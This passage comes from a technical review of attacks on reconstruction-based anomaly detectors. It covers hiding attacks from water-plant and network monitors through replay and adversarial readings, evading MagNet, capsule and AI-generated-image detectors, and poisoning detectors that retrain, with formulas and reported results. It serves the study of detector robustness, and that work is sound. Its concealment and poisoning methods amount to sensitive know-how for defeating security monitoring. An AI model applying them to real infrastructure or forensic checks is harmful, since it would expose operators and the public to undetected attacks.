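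The team compared three ways of falsifying what the detector receives. In a replay attack, the attacker sends readings recorded at the same time of day on an earlier, normal day. The white-box attacker knows the detector and its threshold, and adjusts one reading at a time, keeping each within its normal range, until the reconstruction error reaches the threshold or stops falling. The black-box attacker, who knows only that the detector is a reconstruction model, trains a separate autoencoder on intercepted normal readings and passes the anomalous readings through it, which pulls them towards normal behaviour.

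The table gives the detector's recall during the attacks, so lower values mean better concealment.

| Data and recall without concealment | Readings controlled | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, 0.60 | All 43 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| | 25 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| | 10 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| | 4 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| | One controller's | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| WADI, 0.68 | All 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
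| | 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| | 10 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| | 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| | One controller's | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The white-box attack cut recall on WADI to 0.12 by changing only four readings, but the researchers chose those four with hindsight, because an unrestricted attack had changed them most often. Recall also fell to 0.12 when the attacker could change only the readings from one controller. This test is more realistic, because someone who breaks into a substation gets whatever sensors are connected there. However, WADI has only three controllers, so each one covers a large part of the plant.

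Replay worked best when the attacker controlled all the readings, and it needed no knowledge of the detector. When the attacker controlled only 25 of the 43 BATADAL readings, replay backfired and raised recall from 0.60 to 0.94, for the same reason that replaying a single 0 did in the three-sensor example. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails unless the attacker controls about 95% of the readings, but their own figures include exceptions. For example, replaying one controller's readings on BATADAL cut recall to 0.36, almost as low as the other methods did. This may be because sensors at one site correlate mostly with each other, so replaying them together breaks few correlations. Replay was also at somewhat of a disadvantage in the other partial tests, because it had to use the readings that suited the white-box attack.

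The black-box attack was less predictable. On WADI it did slightly better when the attacker controlled four readings than when they controlled all 82, perhaps because some combinations of altered and unaltered readings fit the plant's behaviour better than others. The attack was weaker when the attacker could observe only one controller's readings, leaving recall at 0.39 on BATADAL and 0.45 on WADI. A shortage of data mattered less, as an attacker with a twentieth of the normal BATADAL data still cut recall to 0.22 on average when controlling every reading.

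All these figures count moments during attacks, not whole attacks. A recall of 0.12 means that the detector flagged about one in eight of those moments, but a single alarm may be enough to send an operator to look. The figures therefore don't show how many of the 15 WADI attacks would have gone entirely unnoticed.

The same black-box method also worked on detectors with other architectures on BATADAL. When the attacker controlled all 43 readings, recall fell from 0.63 to 0.12 for a recurrent network and from 0.67 to 0.18 for a convolutional one. When the attacker controlled only ten, recall fell to 0.29 for the recurrent network and 0.38 for the convolutional one. The attacker trained a model without access to either detector, and the attack presumably transferred because all the models had learned the same relations between pumps, tanks and flows.

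A live test at the WADI testbed came closer to measuring results per attack. The researchers installed the detector, retrained it on 15 hours of normal operation and manipulated the plant's equipment in five ways. The detector caught four of the five. When the researchers also altered, in real time, the readings sent to the detector, it caught none, with either the white-box or the black-box method. The black-box method took about five milliseconds per reading, which was fast enough because readings arrived every ten seconds. The attacker controlled every sensor in this test, so it shows that real-time concealment is feasible, but not how well it works from one substation.

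### How much can a single sensor hide?

Flatscher and colleagues attacked another autoencoder trained on BATADAL data, this one with 51 features. The attacker had white-box access and could make changes of any size, choosing the most influential features separately for each of 407 anomalous samples. When the attacker could change all 51 features, 22.7% of the attempts failed. The failure rate rose to 26.7% with 25 features, 42.1% with 13 and 60.9% with one.

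The detector missed 39% of the anomalies when the attacker could falsify a single feature, but nearly all of those samples had probably been below the threshold before the attack, because the average change to each was about five billionths of a unit, far less than a single step of the attack. If so, falsifying one feature hid almost nothing, and controlling all of them lowered recall from about 0.61 to 0.23. This is roughly in line with Erba and colleagues, whose white-box attack left recall on BATADAL at 0.52 with two readings.

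Flatscher and colleagues also applied adversarial training to their detector, a defence that Erba and colleagues had ruled out for detectors trained only on normal data.

### Readings that no real plant would produce

An attacker can sometimes hide an anomaly without realistic readings. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) tested four published process detectors, none of them an autoencoder, against an attacker who has only recordings of normal operation and knows neither the detector nor the physics of the plant. During an anomaly, the attacker replaces the readings with their long-run average, random noise with the usual mean and spread, or a replay of normal readings.

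The first detector measures how far a single tank-level sensor's recent history lies from the centre of its normal behaviour. The second checks readings against rules extracted from normal data, such as which readings go with which pump settings. The third predicts a pressure sensor's next value and accumulates the prediction errors. The fourth is a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between normal and abnormal readings. It examines three sensors at two moments 100 time steps apart. The researchers rebuilt the second and third detectors because no code was available.

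| Detector | Recall without concealment | Constant average | Random noise | Replay of everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from normal history | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Extracted rules | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Prediction of one sensor | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Support vector machine | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Constant readings defeated three of the four detectors, though a person watching the screen would soon notice that nothing in the plant was changing. The rule-based detector raised no alarm because most of its rules apply when something changes, and a plant that appears stopped breaks none of them. Random noise was less effective because its values jump from one moment to the next, but halving its spread cut the third detector's recall to 0.005.

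Erba and Tippenhauer found that the fourth detector resisted attacks because it checks whether readings are consistent both across sensors and over time, as readings from a real plant are. When the researchers removed the later readings from the input, a constant value (this time the median) brought recall to 0. When they kept both moments but only one sensor, all the attacks succeeded. Training on anomalies did not explain the resistance, since a version trained without them resisted equally well.

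The support vector machine failed against a replay of all three sensors, as any detector probably would. Its recall was 0.77 when two of the three were replayed and 0.96 when one was. The rule-based detector was also meant to check consistency across sensors, but replaying four of 43 readings cut its recall to 0.01. Partial replay backfires only if the detector has actually learned the correlations that the replay breaks. The support vector machine was tested on an easier problem than most, with three sensors from a simulator, and the researchers did not try a white-box attack on it.

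These black-box attackers never test their inputs on the detector. *Black Box Attacks on Deep Anomaly Detectors* (Kuppa, Grzonkowski and colleagues, 2019) considers an attacker who can query the detector a limited number of times. To reduce the number of queries needed, the method first approximates the region of normal data from samples the attacker has collected. It then searches for inputs that will pass the detector's thresholds. The paper reports success against several deep detectors. Erba and colleagues excluded such queries because they could raise an alarm.

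### Network traffic has to remain valid

A network monitor usually summarises packets as features, such as the number of packets and their average size over the last few seconds, before passing them to its model. An attacker can find feature values that the model reconstructs well but be unable to produce traffic with those values. For example, ten packets totalling 500 bytes must average 50 bytes each. If the attacker's search lowers the average to 40 but leaves the packet count and total size unchanged, no real traffic can match the result.

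Early attacks on *Kitsune*, a network monitor that scores traffic with an ensemble of autoencoders, showed that the autoencoders' scores are easy to change, but not that an intruder could change them. *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security* (2019) tested Kitsune against several standard methods from image recognition and measured the changes as distances between feature vectors. According to a survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), nothing guarantees that an attacker could make those changes without destroying the traffic's malicious function.

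Han, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, made the traffic itself the thing to optimise. In slightly simplified notation, their attacker solves

minimise C(E(t′)) + λ · L(t′, t), where t′ must belong to M(t)

The original malicious traffic is t and the altered version is t′. E extracts the features, C scores them, L measures the burden the alteration places on the attacker, and λ weights that burden. M(t) contains only versions of the traffic that still do what the original did. The attacker has no access to the real detector and uses substitutes for C and, if the features are secret, for E.

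The feature extractor E cannot be inverted, so the attacker cannot choose feature values and compute the packets that would produce them. The attacker instead searches for feature values that the detector should accept, then for permitted traffic whose features come as close to those values as possible. When Han and colleagues tested this method on Kitsune, more than 97% of the malicious traffic evaded detection in half of the cases. This is much stronger evidence that an attacker can hide an anomaly than the feature-space results are, and the attack requires less knowledge of the detector.

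The method applies to monitors that ignore packet contents and use only features such as size, timing and volume. Such monitors mostly catch attacks that depend on volume or repetition, such as floods, scans and password guessing. This also limits the attacker, because a flood spread over a whole day may well avoid the alarm but will barely affect the target.

Timing is an attractive target because changing it leaves the packets' contents alone. PANDA, an attack from 2024, arranges the header fields and timing of 235 packets as a black-and-white image, 235 bits wide, and changes only the 32 columns that encode the gaps between packets. Each row of the image converts back into a packet, which appears to solve the problem of E. In 2026, *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* reported that after the altered traffic was saved as packets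 and read in again, its reconstruction error was nearly the same as before the attack. Much of the change was lost because packet timestamps had to be whole microseconds and could not run backwards.

Even the results before conversion are hard to interpret as evasion. The attack's formula, as the paper prints it, increases the reconstruction error. Increasing a model's error is the way to fool a classifier, but a detector that raises an alarm when the reconstruction error is high should catch such traffic more easily. The error was highest at the size of change that the paper calls best for evasion.

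### Do the results hold for newer detectors?

Some of the most careful recent evidence comes from cars. The components of a modern car exchange messages over a shared network, the CAN bus. The network does not authenticate messages, so an intruder who controls one component can send false messages that appear to come from another. In *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) altered sequences of such messages to get them past several detectors on two public datasets. They also checked whether the altered messages kept their malicious meaning, and whether an attacker could prepare them in advance and inject them at the right moment.

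White-box attacks reduced the detectors' performance by up to 60% on the harder dataset. Attackers who had the detector's training data but not its design reduced it by up to 39%, and those who had only similar data, such as recordings from another car of the same model, by up to 43%. With such limited knowledge, some alterations made the attack easier to detect. Autoencoders resisted the attacks better than detectors that predict the next message. Longari and colleagues conclude that success depends heavily on the data, the detector and the attacker's knowledge, so WADI's 0.12 can't be assumed to hold for other systems.

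*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) describes a timing attack on three classifiers trained to recognise attacks, rather than on detectors that score by reconstruction error. Industrial monitors summarise traffic in fixed time windows, so sending a packet slightly earlier or later can move it into the neighbouring window and change the features of both windows. The attacker never queries the detector and does not need a model of normal traffic. The attack made detection worse for malicious traffic with enough packets and had little effect on the rest. An autoencoder that receives the same windowed features might be vulnerable too, but a shifted packet could just as well raise its reconstruction error, as the badly chosen 0 did in the three-sensor example.

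*Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) criticises earlier evasion studies because most target one specific detector and alter either sensor readings or equipment states. The criticism applies to much of the evidence from water systems, which comes from a handful of small testbeds and simulations. None of these newer studies repeats the one-controller experiment on a more recent process detector, so they don't show whether 0.12 is still typical.

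The success of full replay, by contrast, does not depend on the detector's age or design, because the replayed readings were recorded during normal operation. A detector that sees only these readings can detect the attack only when the replay begins or ends, and any other alarms it raises are ones it would also raise during normal operation. A newer model can do better when the attacker controls only some of the sensors, since it may have learned more of the correlations that partial falsification breaks.

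## What happens when reconstruction error is used to screen images?

Reconstruction error is used to screen images in two ways. It can protect a classifier by rejecting images that an autoencoder reconstructs badly. It can also identify AI-generated images, because the autoencoder inside an image generator reconstructs the generator's own output better than it reconstructs photographs. Researchers have defeated both kinds of detector with hard-to-see changes to the images. They lowered the reconstruction error to get images past the detector protecting a classifier, and raised it to pass off generated images as photographs.

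### MagNet and the attack that defeated it

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Meng and Chen (2017) wanted a defence that did not require examples of such attacks, so *MagNet* uses autoencoders trained only on ordinary images. It rejects any image whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. It passes the rest through an autoencoder called the reformer, and the classifier receives only the reconstruction. Meng and Chen expected large alterations to produce large errors, and the reformer to remove small alterations. For colour photographs, MagNet also rejects an image if the classifier's outputs for the original and the reconstruction differ too much.

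The detector depended heavily on the reformer. *Nowhere to Hide* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports that the detector caught every image from a simple attack that could change each pixel by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, but only 3% when the limit was 16. In seven of the nine attack settings compared, it flagged fewer than 1% of the altered images. Its false-alarm rate on clean images was 0.77%, so it did no better than chance there.

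Meng and Chen claimed that MagNet was secure against a grey-box attacker, who knows the classifier and knows that MagNet protects it, but does not know the parameters of MagNet's autoencoders. They also trained several reformers and picked one at random, to make the parameters harder to learn. Six months later, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, broke it under exactly those conditions. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for an altered image x′ that would get past all of them. Their attack solves

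minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · C(x′) + d · D(x′)

The first term keeps the change small. C(x′) falls as the classifier's output on the reconstructions of x′ moves towards the class the attacker wants. D(x′) is the total amount by which the reconstruction errors exceed their thresholds. If the threshold is 0.04 and two of the autoencoders give errors of 0.05 and 0.03, D is 0.01, and lowering the second error further does not reduce it. A search finds the weights c and d.

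Carlini and Wagner set the thresholds on their copies of the MagNet detector to reject 1% of clean images, whereas MagNet rejected only 0.1%. Because their thresholds were stricter, an image that passed their copies had some margin against the real detector.

| Images | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | None | 100% | 1.64 |
| | MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
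| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | None | 100% | 0.30 |
| | MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

The last column gives the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images. Getting past MagNet took changes that were 37% larger for the digits and 50% larger for the photographs, but they were still barely visible. A distance of 0.45, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, changes each number by about two brightness steps out of 255. Carlini and Wagner did not tune their settings, so smaller changes would probably have worked.

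Keeping the autoencoders secret did not help, presumably because autoencoders trained on similar images learn to reconstruct similar things. The black-box attacks on water systems worked for a similar reason. According to *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018), MagNet also fails against attackers who don't know it is in use, if they keep the sum of the absolute pixel changes small.

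Carlini and Wagner also attacked APE-GAN, a defence that uses a generative network to clean images before classification. The altered images were on average 4.3 units from the originals, and the cleaning step increased that distance to 5.8 units instead of reducing it.

### Reconstructing the image from the predicted class

MagNet used its autoencoders only to check whether an image was ordinary. *DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) made the reconstruction depend on the classifier's prediction. It used a capsule network, which represents each class by a vector called a capsule. The vector's length gives the network's confidence that the class is present, and its direction describes features such as the object's pose. A second network reconstructs the image from the capsule of the predicted class alone. If an attacker makes the classifier label a 4 as a 3, the second network has to reconstruct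 the 4 from the capsule for a 3, so the reconstruction error should be large.

Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, tested the method on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and photographs of house numbers (SVHN). They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the errors on clean images. They then built an adaptive attack, meaning one designed against the whole defended system, including the defence. For an attacker who wants a particular wrong class t, the joint objective is to minimise

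β · L(x′, t) + (1 − β) · ‖r(x′) − x′‖

L is the classifier's loss for class t, and r(x′) is the reconstruction from the capsule for that class. The weight β sets the balance between changing the classification and keeping the reconstruction error low. At β = 1 the attack ignores the detector, while at low values it may fail to change the classification. Qin and colleagues found that alternating small steps towards each aim worked better than minimising the sum, and they tuned β to make the attack as strong as possible. The attack could change each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range on digits and 10% on the other images.

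The table compares this attack with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that doesn't take the detector into account. "Fooled" is the percentage of all attempts that fooled the classifier, and "undetected" is the percentage that fooled it and passed the detector.

| Images | Attacker's aim | PGD: fooled | PGD: undetected | Adaptive: fooled | Adaptive: undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
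| Digits | Chosen class | 86 | 0 | 50.7 | 33.7 |
| | Any wrong class | 99 | 0 | 88.1 | 37.9 |
| Clothing | Chosen class | 55 | 10 | 53.7 | 29.8 |
| | Any wrong class | 87 | 51 | 84.9 | 75.5 |
| House numbers | Chosen class | 84 | 46 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| | Any wrong class | 99 | 68 | 98.9 | 97.5 |

On digits, the detector caught every successful PGD attack, but it caught about a third of the adaptive attacks that succeeded in getting an image classified as a chosen class. Trying to evade the detector as well as fool the classifier cut the attack's success rate from 86% to 50.7%.

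The detector stopped few attacks on images of house numbers. Of the altered images that fooled the classifier, it caught about 3% when the attacker aimed for a chosen class and 1.4% when any wrong class would do. It flags about 5% of clean images, so these altered images were less likely to be flagged than unaltered ones. Even Carlini and Wagner's attack, which was designed for undefended classifiers and looks for the smallest change that works, got past the detector in 90% of its attempts at a chosen class. Qin and colleagues attribute the weakness to the distance measure, which reflects visual similarity less well in colour photographs than in simple digits.

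The capsule network still did better than ordinary convolutional networks. On digits, 68.1% of adaptive attacks got past a convolutional network with the same kind of class-dependent reconstruction, compared with 33.7% for the capsule network. When the attacker lacked the real parameters and had to use a substitute network with the same design, only 1.0% of attacks got past the capsule detector.

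Qin and colleagues also argue that many of the undetected images were not really adversarial, because the attack had made them look like the wrong class and a person might misread them too. Their follow-up, *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2020), adds two tests to the detector. These flag an image if another class's capsule would reconstruct it better than the predicted class's, or if the classifier assigns the reconstruction to a different class from the image. The paper's adaptive attack has a term for each of the three tests. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, fewer than half of the attempts produced the attacker's target class. In a human study, participants often labelled the undetected images as the target class.

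That argument is a fair defence of the classifier, which can hardly read a redrawn digit better than people can, but a weaker defence of the detector, which was meant to detect tampering.

Part of the capsule network's advantage came from being tested against weak attacks. Its early layers cast votes for each class, and a repeated calculation called routing decides how much weight each vote gets. Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, suspected that routing was hiding the gradients that attacks use, so they attacked the votes directly. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the network's accuracy under attack from 17.3% to 4.83%. An adaptive attack built on the same idea also bypassed the reconstruction-based detector. The undetected rates from 2019 are therefore probably too low, even though the people who measured them were trying to break their own defence.

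### Later detectors and attackers who know of them

Most later autoencoder detectors have been tested only against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. In *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020) applied autoencoders to a classifier's hidden layers, where the effect of a small change to the image tends to be larger. They reported AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.99 without training on attacks, but all five attacks were standard ones aimed at the classifier.

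In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks via Subset Scanning of Autoencoder Activations and Reconstruction Error*, Cintas, Speakman and colleagues (2020) looked for groups of pixels or network units that were unusual together. On digits, scanning the reconstruction error for such groups gave AUROCs of at least 0.983, compared with 0.574 to 0.751 for the average error. The attacks targeted a separate convolutional classifier and were not designed to evade the scan.

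In *DAFAR*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2021) reconstructed each image from the classifier's own features and detected every altered digit from one standard attack. They define an attacker with full knowledge of the defence but mainly consider one who does not know it exists, arguing that commercial software keeps such details confidential. They call this second attacker grey-box, although MagNet's grey-box attacker knew that there was a defence. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) also assumed an attacker unaware of the defence. Their detector combines the reconstruction error with the change in the classifier's output. Its average recall on CIFAR-10 was 94%, with false alarms on 10% of clean images.

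Of these later designs, only the 2020 capsule detector was tested by its designers against an adaptive attack. The others may well be harder to evade than MagNet was, since they use more information than one reconstruction error. But MagNet also looked strong until someone included its autoencoders in the attack. High recall against attacks that ignore a detector doesn't show how well it would catch attacks designed to evade it.

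### How a generator's autoencoder identifies its own images

When the task is to identify AI-generated images, a low reconstruction error suggests that an image is generated. Many image generators are latent diffusion models, which contain an autoencoder and a second network. The second network starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a new code in the autoencoder's latent space, and the decoder turns that code into an image. Every image generated this way therefore lies on the surface of possible decoder outputs described earlier, so the same autoencoder can usually reconstruct it accurately. A photograph usually has a larger error because it need not lie on that surface.

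Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, turned this into a detector that needs no training of its own. Its score is

d(x, x̂)

where x̂ is the reconstruction from the generator's autoencoder and d is LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, computed from the features of a neural network. A score below a threshold suggests a generated image.

The weakness of this score is that simple images are easy to reconstruct whoever made them. HFI, a later detector, corrects for this by subtracting the error on a blurred copy:

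d(x, x̂) − d(b, b̂)

Here b is the blurred copy and b̂ is its reconstruction. Suppose a photograph of a blank wall has an error of 0.010 and a generated picture of a crowd has an error of 0.015. AEROBLADE would rank the photograph as more likely to be generated. If the errors on the blurred copies are 0.002 and 0.012, the HFI scores are 0.008 and 0.003, so HFI correctly ranks the crowd picture as more likely to be generated.

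RDD, from 2026, also compares an image's reconstruction error with that of a rotated copy. Rotating a photograph hardly affects how well the autoencoder reconstructs it, but rotating a generated image makes it harder to reconstruct. RDD combines this comparison with HFI's correction into an image score. It also computes a latent score, which compares how accurately the generator's diffusion network can remove noise from the image's code and from a rotated version of the code. The final score is the image score multiplied by the square of the latent score.

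An operator who does not know which generator made an image can run any of these detectors with several autoencoders and keep the lowest score.

### Raising the error

In August 2026, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, attacked all three detectors. Ricker and Fischer had helped to create AEROBLADE, so this was partly an attack on their own work. With g as the encoder and h as the decoder, they tried two ways to choose a change δ within the budget:

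- the latent-space attack maximises ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖, which pushes the code of the altered image as far as possible from the original code
- the pixel-space attack maximises d(x + δ, h(g(x + δ))), the difference between the altered image and its own reconstruction

Neither formula involves a particular detector, so the same altered images were used against all three. The attacker needs only an autoencoder, and anyone who has generated an image with an open model already has the right one. For images from Midjourney, a commercial service, the attack used the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2, which had suited Midjourney images in earlier work.

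The test set contained 300 generated images, from Midjourney, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and 100 real photographs. Demchenko and colleagues altered only the generated images. Every detector's AUROC fell as the perturbation budget grew, reaching 0.5 or less at a budget of 3/255 or 4/255. RDD withstood slightly larger budgets than HFI, and HFI withstood larger budgets than AEROBLADE.

Because the attack altered every generated image, an AUROC of 0.5 means the score had become useless. The test used only 100 photographs, so the exact budget at which each detector failed is less certain than the fall in AUROC.

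The pixel-space attack was stronger than the latent-space attack but left more visible traces. At a budget of 3/255 on Midjourney images, its average LPIPS distance from the original was about 0.38, compared with 0.24. An attacker who expects a person to look at the image may prefer the latent-space attack.

Raising the error is probably easier than lowering it. Almost any change turns a generated image into one the decoder can't produce exactly, which raises the error. To fool a capsule detector, an attacker has to bring the image closer to its reconstruction while keeping it misclassified. With the two flow meters, too, causing a false alarm took a much smaller change than hiding a mismatch.

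In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) attacked AEROBLADE and two detectors that rely on the diffusion network, DIRE and LaRE². DIRE turns an image into noise and back and trains a classifier on the residual. LaRE² adds noise to the image's code and measures how badly the network predicts that noise. Each test used 5,000 photographs and 5,000 generated images, and the white-box attacker tried to make photographs look generated and generated images look like photographs. With a budget of 8/255, accuracy fell to nearly 0% for all three detectors on all four generators tested.

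Treating a low error as suspicious, instead of a high one, gives no protection, because an attacker can then evade the detector by raising the error rather than lowering it. A detector that mislabels real photographs as generated can also do harm, for example by discrediting a genuine news picture.

### Other autoencoders, compression and blur

An attacker often does not know which autoencoders the operator uses. Taking the lowest score from several should help the operator, because the attacker then has to raise the error on all of them. Demchenko and colleagues tested this by attacking one autoencoder at a time and running the detectors with the others. The attacks also worked well against autoencoders they had not targeted, and the pixel-space attack again did more damage. Detectors that used only the Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder tended to keep the highest AUROC, whichever autoencoder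 the attacker had targeted. Even on clean images, adding autoencoders did not always help, because newer ones reconstruct everything more accurately, including photographs.

Jiang and colleagues tested an attacker with access to neither the target detector's method nor the generator whose images had trained the detector. Average accuracy fell to between 49% and 52% because the detectors had started to put every image in the same class. On a balanced test set, this gives 50% accuracy whether all the generated images pass or none does, so the fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a forger would succeed.

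Most images on the internet have been compressed or resized, which might destroy an attacker's carefully chosen changes, but an operator could not rely on this to remove the attack. Light JPEG compression, at a quality setting of 90, made Demchenko and colleagues' altered images slightly easier to detect, as did a little blur. Stronger compression or blur cancelled the benefit because it also made the detectors worse at recognising unaltered generated images.

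Deliberately cleaning the images worked no better. Jiang and colleagues added noise to the images and had a diffusion model remove it, hoping this would also remove the attacker's changes, but accuracy stayed at about 50% in most cases. On unattacked images, the same treatment cut accuracy to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE, because it also removed the small residuals that distinguish photographs from generated images.

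Jiang and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. DIRE's accuracy under attack remained at 0% for three generators and reached 3.4% for the fourth. LaRE² did better, with 90.3% on images from Flux and 23.1% to 38.5% on images from the other generators. They attribute the gap to the small size of the residuals that DIRE examines. The attack changed these residuals by about 90% of their original size, leaving the classifier little to learn from.

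The most encouraging result for defenders comes from RDD's latent score, which Demchenko and colleagues left out of their main tests and examined separately on 100 Midjourney images. When the attack's changes were very small, the score's AUROC was close to 0.5, because the diffusion network of Stable Diffusion 2 handled these images and photographs about equally well. The latent score improved as the attack grew stronger, since the changes that raised the reconstruction error also moved the images away from what the diffusion network had learned. Including it made the full RDD score clearly harder to defeat with the latent-space attack, but helped much less against the pixel-space attack.

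However, neither attack was designed to control the latent score. An attacker with access to the diffusion network could add that score to the attack's objective, as Carlini and Wagner did with MagNet's detectors. Demchenko and colleagues did not test how much of the improvement would remain against such an attack.

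## How can an attacker change what the detector learns to reconstruct?

An attacker who can influence the training data may not need to disguise the attack itself. They can supply inputs that slightly resemble the planned attack, wait until the detector has learned to reconstruct them, and then supply inputs that resemble the attack more closely. Researchers have done this with network traffic, recordings from a water-treatment plant and a simulated chemical plant. This method, called poisoning, is slower than evasion, and an attacker who changes the inputs too quickly sets off the alarm.

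### Why operators retrain detectors

What counts as normal changes over time. Network traffic, for example, varies strongly with the time of day (Kloft and Laskov, 2010, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*). *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) cites a comparison of two datasets from the same industrial testbed. The plant's behaviour had drifted so much between the recordings that a detector trained on the older dataset was useless on the newer one. Operators therefore retrain detectors on recent data, perhaps once a week, and some detectors update after every observation.

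Nobody can check all of the training data by hand. An outsider who cannot alter stored records may still be able to add to them by sending traffic or falsifying sensor readings. Operators usually leave inputs that raised an alarm out of retraining, so the poisoned inputs must look normal to the current detector. But each retraining on them slightly shifts the boundary of what the detector accepts as normal, so the next batch can deviate a little more.

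### A detector that reconstructs every input as the mean

The simplest case is a detector that reconstructs every input as c, the mean of the n points it has seen. The reconstruction error then depends only on an input's distance from c, so the threshold amounts to a radius r. The attacker wants the detector to accept a point outside that radius. Each poisoned point has to lie within r of the mean, and the one that helps most lies exactly r away, in the direction of the planned attack. If u is a step of length one in that direction, the new mean is

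c′ = (n·c + c + r·u) / (n + 1) = c + r·u / (n + 1)

The next point can lie r beyond the new mean, and it moves the mean by r/(n + 2). After i points the total shift is

r · [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)] ≈ r · ln(1 + i/n)

A shift of s radii therefore takes about n(eˢ − 1) points. With n = 1,000, a shift of one radius takes about 1,718 points and is enough to hide an attack two radii from the original mean. The number of points grows exponentially with the shift because each new point moves the mean less than the one before. The same is true of legitimate points, so the detector becomes ever slower to follow real changes.

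A detector that uses only the n most recent points adapts faster, but poisoned points also shift it faster. In the version that is easiest to analyse, whenever the detector adds a new point, it removes the equivalent of one point located at the current mean. Each poisoned point then moves the mean by r/n, where r is the detector's radius, however many came before. Kloft and Laskov prove that the shift after i poisoned points is i/n radii.

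| Shift of the mean | Points needed if the detector keeps all data | Points needed with a window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Removing a random point gives the same result on average. Removing the oldest point, the usual meaning of a window of recent data, is slightly worse for the defender. The removed points come from around the original mean, so each replacement moves the mean further, and the attacker needs only about 693 points to move it by the first radius.

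Kloft and Laskov also considered removing the old point nearest to the new one, which keeps the stored data varied. In simulations with 100 stored points, the attacker's progress was still linear, and when the data had many features it was faster than with the average removed.

All these figures assume that the attacker supplies every new point. Suppose instead that they supply a share ν, and the rest are normal points scattered around the original mean. When the mean has moved D radii, an average new point pushes it forward by ν/n radii and pulls it back by (1 − ν)D/n. These balance when

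D = ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who supplies 10% of the data can shift the mean by a ninth of a radius on average, no matter how long they continue. They would have to supply half of the data to shift it by a full radius.

This is the most reassuring result in the literature on poisoning, but it depends on two generous assumptions, that the normal data do not drift and that the detector keeps accepting all of them. In practice, a detector whose mean has moved will reject some normal inputs on the side it has moved away from, which weakens the pull back towards the original mean. Kloft and Laskov call the second assumption "rather artificial" and drop it later in their analysis. The rejected inputs would at least cause false alarms, and Kloft and Laskov find that an operator who stops the learning when these become too frequent also limits the attacker considerably.

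### Turning the PCA subspace

A PCA detector's score doesn't change when a point moves along the learned subspace, so an attacker can try to turn that subspace towards the planned attack by adding variation in the attack's direction to the training data. Because variance depends on squared distances, a few large changes can have a lot of influence.

Suppose traffic on two network links varies independently, with a variance of 9 on the first link and 1 on the second. A PCA detector that keeps one direction will keep that of the first link, so only deviations on the second count as error. A flood that raises both links 10 units above their means has a mean squared reconstruction error of (0 + 100)/2 = 50.

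Now the attacker adds the same amount to both links throughout the training week, either 0 or 4 units at random. This adds 4 to each link's variance and makes the two links rise and fall together. The direction of greatest variance turns by 22.5 degrees, halfway towards the direction of the flood, and the reconstruction error for the same flood falls to about 14.6. The average error on the training data rises from 0.5 to 1.67. A threshold set at ten times that average rises from 5 to 16.7, so the detector misses the flood.

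Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested this on data from Abilene, an American research network with 12 main nodes. Their detector fitted four directions to a week of traffic volumes, measured every five minutes on 54 links, and then monitored the following week. To get a denial-of-service flood across the network unnoticed that week, the attacker added useless traffic, or chaff, along the flood's planned route during the training week.

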